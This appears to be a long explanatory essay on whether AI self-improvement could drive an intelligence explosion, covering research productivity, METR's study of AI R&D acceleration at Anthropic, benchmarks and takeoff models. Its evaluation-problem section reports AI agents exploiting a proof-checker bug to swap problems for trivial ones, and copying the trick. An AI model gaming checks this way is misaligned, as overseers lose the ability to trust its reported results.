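Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but that keeping up this pace took roughly eighteen times as much research by the end. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

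Whether the chip figures show research productivity rising or falling depends on how it is measured. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times, to around three million times its starting level. Productivity fell eighteen-fold when measured as percentage growth per unit of research, but rose more than 100,000-fold when measured as capacity added per unit of research. For a feedback loop, the useful measure is the number of times capacity doubles for each doubling of research effort. Research effort doubled about four times while capacity doubled about 21 times, a return of about 5. If extra capacity had turned directly into extra research effort, a return that high would have been more than enough for an explosion.

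Doubling a chip's capacity does not double the amount of chip design it does. AI software comes closer to a self-improvement loop, because more efficient software supplies more research labour once AI can do the research. The drug figures are harder to reinterpret, because approvals are a simple count, and approvals per dollar fell however they are graphed.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of past progress in AI software, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Both imply that progress would not accelerate by itself if the research workforce stayed the same size. This leaves open whether better AI could supply the extra research effort needed for progress to accelerate.

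Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI speeds up research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gaining one point takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute, from either more chips or better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and staff and computing power have grown at roughly the same rate, so the researchers put the return to research at about 1, meaning that efficiency grows in proportion to research inputs. At that return, acceleration sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain per point at about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

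By these figures, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. If research productivity rises 9 percent per point, it doubles every eight points, but it would have to double about every five for the loop to be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table varies only this rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

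| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent would be enough to reach the threshold. But research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9 percent is also uncertain because it comes from engineers' self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the loop is still below the threshold, but the data are too poor to rule out that it has reached it.

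### Can more researchers make up for scarce experiments?

AI could supply a huge amount of research labour without supplying any more chips to run experiments on. Experiments already use most of companies' research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and nearly all the rest went into experiments.

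Suppose labour and experiments matter equally to research progress at first, and then labour grows 100-fold while the number of experiments stays the same. How much faster research goes depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

| How labour and experiments combine | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 50 times |
| Each can partly replace the other | 10 times |
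| Each is a poor replacement for the other | 2 times |
| Research needs both in fixed proportions | none |

The middle rows use standard formulas from economics, with elasticities of substitution of 1 and 0.5. In the third row, even infinitely many researchers could not achieve much more than a factor of 2.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power to try to find out which case describes the leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour easily replaced computing power, which would allow rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour and computing power were strong complements, so a shortage of chips would severely hold back research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.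 The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, which outsiders cannot easily tell.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

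Uneven progress can also create a bottleneck. If two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts it is good at improving until the other parts use most of the computing power.

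A shortage of data could have the same effect, but part of that shortage may be a shortage of research labour. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a comparison of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. An automated AI researcher could do that kind of work, though it could not as easily produce records of events that nobody observed.

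### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study so far of a working self-improvement loop. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

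METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affect this result, and an earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

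METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If so, the rest of the research process must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold, so each has contributed roughly half of the growth in effective compute. If Anthropic's progress had the same mix and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithmic efficiency would have had to improve 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

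How much of this is due to AI is less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but regards that figure as very uncertain. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in public models on three of four measures, but linked it instead to reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. But companies were already selling reasoning models for much of METR's baseline period, so the arrival of these models alone can't easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025.

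The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller, because someone who becomes twelve times as fast at half of a job, and no faster at the other half, gets through only about 1.8 times as much work.

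Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code should still mean researchers achieve more than twice as much, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

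Readers cannot properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the company was also about to sell shares to the public.

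Outsiders have one sign that METR formed its own view rather than repeating Anthropic's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR saw a private version of the same risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

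### What it means for Claude to lead 26 percent of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AI playing no part to AI working with no human involved. At the second-highest level AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and did none fully autonomously.

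Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If newer models rate Claude's contribution more generously than a person would, the index could rise too quickly.

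The index also measures how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the work gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its work to AI and finish no sooner if a shortage of chips was holding up its projects. The rise from almost nothing to 26 percent in six months is still strong evidence that Claude's role has changed, and it fits METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly as an assistant. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

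### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In a September 2026 guest essay on Noahpinion, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2, much lower than the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply. The difference matters even though both estimates are below 1. If every gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, an initial gain of 1 eventually adds up to 2.5, compared with less than 1.2 at a strength of 0.15.

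Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80 percent of those that would take about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tasks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the tasks differ.

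An automated researcher would have to do many such tasks in a row. If it had an 80 percent chance of success at each 15-minute step and never repaired a mistake, it would complete fewer than one in a thousand eight-hour days without an error. This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it shows why a model that is useful for 15-minute tasks may be far from replacing a researcher.

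But these records are a poor guide to how strong the loop is. An assistant who needs frequent correction can still help a team work twice as fast, and METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from this kind of help. The OpenAI records also end in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Naam's other main theme is diminishing returns, but how strong they look again depends on the choice of axes. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch index. The next 15 points take another tenfold increase, so a graph of the index against effective compute flattens quickly. But Naam also quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles with every five points. On that scale, the same 15 points are an eightfold improvement, nearly in proportion to the tenfold increase in compute, so the flattening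 almost disappears.

Neither graph shows whether the loop sustains itself. To find out, one has to trace a gain through the whole loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of capability scale then doesn't affect the result, because stretching the scale makes the first link look stronger and the second weaker by the same factor. Flattening returns can stop an explosion, as Naam says, but a curve that flattens on one capability scale doesn't show that they will.

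METR's result doesn't settle the disagreement either, because in Burtsev's model rapid progress alone is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A speed-up of 1.9 could be a one-time gain from adopting good coding assistants. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how much each further gain in capability speeds up the work, and Anthropic keeps the figures that might show this private.

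### Has anyone shown that acceleration will last?

Thorstad's main complaint is that the case for an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within eighteen months and then goes to infinity. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

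The 2026 evidence, which covers about a year at one company, does not meet his standard. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption and say that nobody knows when friction will start to slow it.

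Thorstad's argument is mostly about a long acceleration, but AI research could speed up for two or three years and then slow down as easy improvements run out. By then it might have produced machines far more capable than people. A forecaster who expects this short burst needs much less evidence than one who expects growth to approach infinity, though a single year in which the pace of research doubled would not be enough.

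### Choosing experiments

Most of these findings concern the cost of research. Anthropic could have got the same speed-up from a huge number of mediocre assistants as from a few brilliant ones, so neither METR's figure nor the return to research is strong evidence of whether people are close to the limits of intelligence. The benchmark TasteVal is more directly relevant to the adaptation view because it measures how much a researcher learns from each experiment.

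*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model reads the problem and describes an experiment. A separate AI coder, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single chip and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder but had no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

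If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The interval is wide mainly because models did far better on some problems than on others, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's result. They kept the problems secret so that future models cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the problems are.

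The trend again depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months, compared with every fourteen months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Both can be true because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The multiplier is more useful to a company that is short of chips, while final quality matters more to one that wants results no human could get.

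TasteVal also gives some evidence on the compute bottleneck. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, the chip time it needed to reach the same score fell by a factor of about 1.4. The confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so there could be no true effect. If the effect is real, AI can partly make up for scarce experiments by thinking longer about the ones it runs.

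For the adaptation view, the main result has similar implications to GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. If Opus 5.5 really gets 2.3 times as much from its experiments as the best expert, that expert is at most 43 percent as efficient as the best possible researcher on these problems. At the lower end of the interval, the expert is at most 87 percent as efficient, which would be close to the kind of limit Chollet has in mind. As before, part of the advantage may come from prior knowledge, since the experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field beforehand, while the model had trained on a vast amount of text.

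Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict an experiment's score before it ran. They repeated 24 experiments with fresh random settings to estimate how much of the score is unpredictable noise. Models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy this noise allows. A better researcher could therefore skip some experiments by predicting their results, but only until the remaining uncertainty is mostly noise.

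Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' official submissions. Their human experts did not invent any either, and 72 percent of the human submissions combined known methods. The problems apparently did not require invention, so the result does not show whether AI can invent or, as critics of self-improvement often say, only recombines existing ideas.

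Results on less clearly defined problems give the adaptation view more support. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the models had to work out what would count as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had to investigate the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the papers' authors judged the work. The agents could set up experiments, but they chose hypotheses badly and continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

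Patel answers that AI research has many clear measures of its own, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. A self-improvement loop can make a lot of progress with goals like that. Someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving, and TasteVal doesn't cover that part of research.

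## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

An AI laboratory is an unusually easy environment to learn in. An AI system that proposes a faster way to train a small model can measure within hours how well it works. A diplomat may wait years to learn whether a treaty will hold, and people may never agree on whose idea made the difference. If intelligence is a fit between a mind and its environment, a self-improvement loop inside a laboratory could produce a superhuman AI researcher that is not superhuman at much else.

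The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, distinguishes a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, from a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi expects a superhuman researcher to produce the more general system quickly by building better AI. An adaptation theorist would ask what the general system would practise on to learn other white-collar work.

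### How training fits a model to the laboratory

Companies prepare models for technical work largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an attempt succeeded. It works as follows:

1. Engineers build a practice environment, which consists of a task, some tools and a program that checks the result.
2. The model attempts the task several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
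3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The process repeats over a large number of tasks.

A simple version of the adjustment in step 4 is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar{r}) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

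where:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.
- $y_i$ is one of the $n$ attempts, and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model produces it.
- $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of training therefore strengthens whatever the checker rewards, on tasks the model can already do some of the time. An ability that no checker measures can improve only as a side effect.

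In Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a podcast debate from August 2026, Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes environments that would teach models to do AI research. A model might have to train a small language model on eight chips as fast as possible, or find a bug hidden in a training recipe. Greenblatt thinks AI research suits this method even better than mathematics does, because a researcher trying to halve the training time can see when the work is half done, while a mathematician often cannot tell whether a proof is close. Judgement about very large experiments is the hardest part to check, because companies can run only a few.

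If intelligence is adaptation, a system that improves at AI research should develop abilities shaped by that work, much as the path of Simon's ant was shaped by the beach. Lambert (2026) predicts roughly this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips, which will make experiments much easier, but he doubts that this will make the models dramatically different in nature.

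### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, developed this prediction into a full argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects a data centre full of isolated AI researchers to raise its scores on tests of business or politics without becoming much better at either.

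Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. For most jobs, AI companies have plenty of writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. Code is the main exception, because a program is itself text. A model that has read a lot of advice about the board game Dominion can write convincing advice, but its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

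More efficient learning would not help where there is nothing to learn from. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to learn to program. He thinks most kinds of work today are in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

Reed thinks simulations would not help much either, because whoever builds a simulated market has to know already how its customers behave. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that some of this information does not exist until people face a real choice and make it. AI companies would therefore have to put their models to work in the economy, or build factories and other businesses of their own. Both would take time and a lot of money.

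Reed warns that he often makes his claims flippantly, and admits that his view of what data the companies have is partly a guess. His argument works well against the idea that a model could leave the data centre already expert at everything, but less well against the idea that it could learn fast once it arrives. A thousand copies in a thousand offices would gather almost three years of experience in a day if they could pool what they learned, though they would still have to wait two years to see how a two-year contract turned out. Reed answers that nobody could develop a method for learning this fast without varied real problems to test it on, but the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 already offer a partial substitute.

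### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues describe a closely related obstacle, which they call the evaluation problem. A self-improvement loop requires a way to tell whether each new system is better than the last, but a powerful optimiser can reach the top score on a fixed test or exploit its bugs.

Luck alone can mislead a laboratory that chooses training recipes by their test scores. Suppose it tries 1,000 recipes, none of which affects a model's skill at negotiation, and scores each one on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best recipe will seem to bring a gain of about 6.5 points. Repeating the test would show that this gain was luck, but it would not reveal a flaw in the test itself, such as a grader that prefers long answers. Reed notes that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept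 on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark.

AI agents can fool the checker even in mathematics, where standards of proof are unusually exact. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents denounced the cheating and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. Fields with vaguer standards will probably be harder to protect.

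Once AI systems surpass human ability, people can no longer supply the right answers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could compete with each other or set each other problems, which would produce new tests quickly. Another possibility is to judge systems by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Progress of that kind is harder to fake, but the feedback would be rare and slow.

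### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, hypothesized that a system trained mainly on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The paper calls this deeper limit the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn concepts such as force and causality from human writing, while people took millennia to form those concepts from experience. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, however much text it had.

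If the barrier is real, a single AI system might surpass people only in speed and memory, though large groups of systems could still go much further. Systems that did form new concepts would have to wait for experiments to test those concepts.

A good new concept may also score badly at first. Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's Sun-centred model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, because Copernicus gave the planets circular orbits. A training process that rewarded only accurate predictions would have discarded the better theory.

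The evidence for the barrier is thin, because the Newton example is a thought experiment. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying human games, so a neural network can discover good strategies by itself when its environment gives constant feedback. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier. But chess has fixed rules and a definite winner, which the search for a new scientific concept lacks.

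### How scarce is the data?

Even if AI can learn from the real world, collecting the data may be slow. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects AI developers would need months of recordings before they could start, that their first attempt would fail, and that such delays would stretch a takeoff over several more years.

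Practice environments also take effort to build. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that sells them, where an engineer spends a week building one that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs another company that sells them, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Only a few people are skilled enough at these attacks to design the tasks.

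Greenblatt doubts that expert data matters this much. He estimates that AI companies spend ten to twenty times as much on computing power as on data. Patel objected that oil accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the economy, which would still stop without it. He is right that an input can be essential even if it is a small share of spending. Greenblatt has a stronger argument about the environments, which he thinks have improved since 2024 mainly because researchers have learned what to build and because AI now does much of the building. An automated researcher could do more of both, at least in fields where it can recognise good work.

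### Learning how to learn

The main reply to Reed is that an AI system's research skills need not carry over to law or medicine, as long as it can invent a method that learns those fields quickly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Transformer that such methods must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars required. If an AI system could quickly learn many unrelated digital skills, Davidson thinks, a small sample of real-world tasks might be enough to confirm that its learning method works generally. But the teenager has also spent about 16 years watching objects and people move, so the 20-hour figure understates the experience involved.

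Greenblatt says a company might build such a learner by training a model in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out its situation, use limited resources and recover from mistakes. The model could then join TSMC and learn the job there. He sees early signs of this in programming. Within an hour, a current model can understand a large, unfamiliar codebase about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has spent two years on it. Earlier models matched perhaps a day of human experience.

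He also argues that AI may not need to be a general learner to transform the world. It could do so by becoming extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots, even if it remained poor at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns, in which case skill in Parliament would hardly matter. Such an AI would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, but that distinction might not matter to a forecaster worried about the consequences.

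### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was long sceptical of a fast takeoff, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that the year's results in mathematics changed his mind. AI had solved famous problems by connecting ideas from different fields and persisting for a very long time. He accepts Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields, but points out that it solved the problems without this ability.

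Patel thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, while an AI company wants a cheaper or smarter model and can use a method nobody understands. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already recognised the value of its central component, attention.

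In replies to his critics, Patel concedes that current AI is narrow, since GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. Yet he says it does almost everything far better than GPT-3, and he expects automated research to fit an equally large advance into one year. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI cannot game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that text prediction is not the only good general measure, and suggests measuring how fast a model masters a new video game. He also proposes testing how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity, a test much like Genewein's thought experiment.

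He adds that good methods spread to other fields. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to generate images well. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use these models in many fields.

The transformer example shows that a method can carry over to new fields, which is different from a skill carrying over. A transformer trained only to translate cannot draw. Researchers had to train other transformers on pictures, which the internet had in vast supply. Patel and Reed can therefore both be partly right. Better methods reduce how much data each new field requires, but in some fields the companies may have almost no data.

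### Evidence on transfer

An early prediction that skill at mathematics would carry over broadly to other work proved wrong. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, a mathematics educator, in 2023 whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson thought winning gold would be one more benchmark, and Patel now agrees.

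Experiments on smaller models have had mixed results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it lose general skills.

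*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of reasoning. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other kinds of problem. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they improved much only when trained on the same kind of problem. The researchers attributed the difference to how often each kind appears in the text used to train the models before reinforcement learning. Transfer that depends on earlier training fits Reed's account. But all six kinds have answers that a program can check, so the experiment provides little evidence about managing people or negotiating.

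Greenblatt says it is hard to name a field in which AI did not improve a lot between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, even among fields where success is difficult to check. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because companies were also adding data from many of those fields. AI also remains weak at some skills despite this progress. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but also calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

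The unevenness extends to very simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when a question counted as correct only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

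Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly, so it exaggerates how often AI fails at simple things. It is better evidence that reasoning has not carried over well from text to pictures, as the adaptation view predicts. But a system that is right at least 96 percent of the time is still capable outside its speciality.

Even within AI research, skill on benchmarks can fail to carry over to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own work. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks mostly use tidy tasks that a program can mark, and real research is messier.

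Weak transfer could still matter if the gains in AI research were large enough. Suppose skill in another field grows as a fixed power of skill at AI research. If the exponent is 0.1, a thousandfold gain in research skill only doubles skill in the other field. If it is 0.5, the same gain increases that skill about 32-fold. The exponent probably differs from field to field, and the experiments so far are too small to estimate it.

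### Results that would count against each side

Rising scores in many fields cannot settle the dispute while companies keep training their models on practice in those fields. In a better test, outsiders would choose several kinds of work, a company would exclude practice data for that work from its training, and experts would judge the results without knowing who produced them.

If a model from a highly automated laboratory matched experienced professionals within days of starting the held-out work, Reed would be wrong that broad ability requires long deployment. Adaptation theorists would also have to accept that fitting a mind to one environment can prepare it for very different ones. Patel and Greenblatt would be wrong if automated research brought several years' worth of progress in training efficiency and text prediction, but the model still did the held-out work poorly after having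 time to learn on the job.

Some less demanding tests may come sooner. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Success at the games would be weak evidence against Reed, since a model can practise a game millions of times. A robot that learned to fold laundry after only a few hours with real cloth would be stronger evidence against his view.

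## What each view implies for takeoff speed and catastrophic risk

A forecaster has to choose a number corresponding to each of three questions: whether intelligence is a single quantity, whether it has a ceiling near the human level, and whether self-improvement accelerates. If intelligence is not a single quantity, gains in AI research may transfer poorly to other work. A ceiling near the human level would cut growth short. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends mainly on the return to research.

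### One forecast, changed three ways

Suppose an AI system starts at the human level, 1, in both AI research and other work. Its research skill follows the growth equation with a ceiling, and its skill at other work equals its research skill raised to a fixed power, the transfer exponent. The forecaster begins with a return to research of 1.5 (so that $r$ is 1.2), a ceiling of a million and a transfer exponent of 0.5. If we count ten times the human level at other work as superintelligence, the AI reaches it once its research skill has risen a hundredfold.

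| Change to the forecast | Years to ten times the human level in other work |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Ceiling of 200 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling of 50 | never (stops at 7 times) |
| Return to research of 0.75 ($r$ = 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Transfer exponent of 0.25 | 4.2 |
| Transfer exponent of 0.1 | never (stops at 4 times) |

These settings are invented, and changing the overall pace would lengthen or shorten all the times by the same proportion. The ceiling mainly affects whether superintelligence arrives. Lowering it from a million to 200 delays takeoff by only four months, but lowering it to 50 prevents superintelligence. Halving the return to research makes takeoff two and a half times as long but doesn't prevent it.

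The limit on AI's other skills depends on both the ceiling on its research skill and how much of that skill transfers. With a transfer exponent of 0.1, AI is a hundred times as good as people at AI research after three years but only 58 percent better at everything else. Even if its research skill reaches the ceiling of a million times the human level, its other skills can't exceed four times the human level. An adaptation theorist who doesn't put a low limit on intelligence may therefore still expect a low limit in most kinds of work.

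### What forecasters expect now

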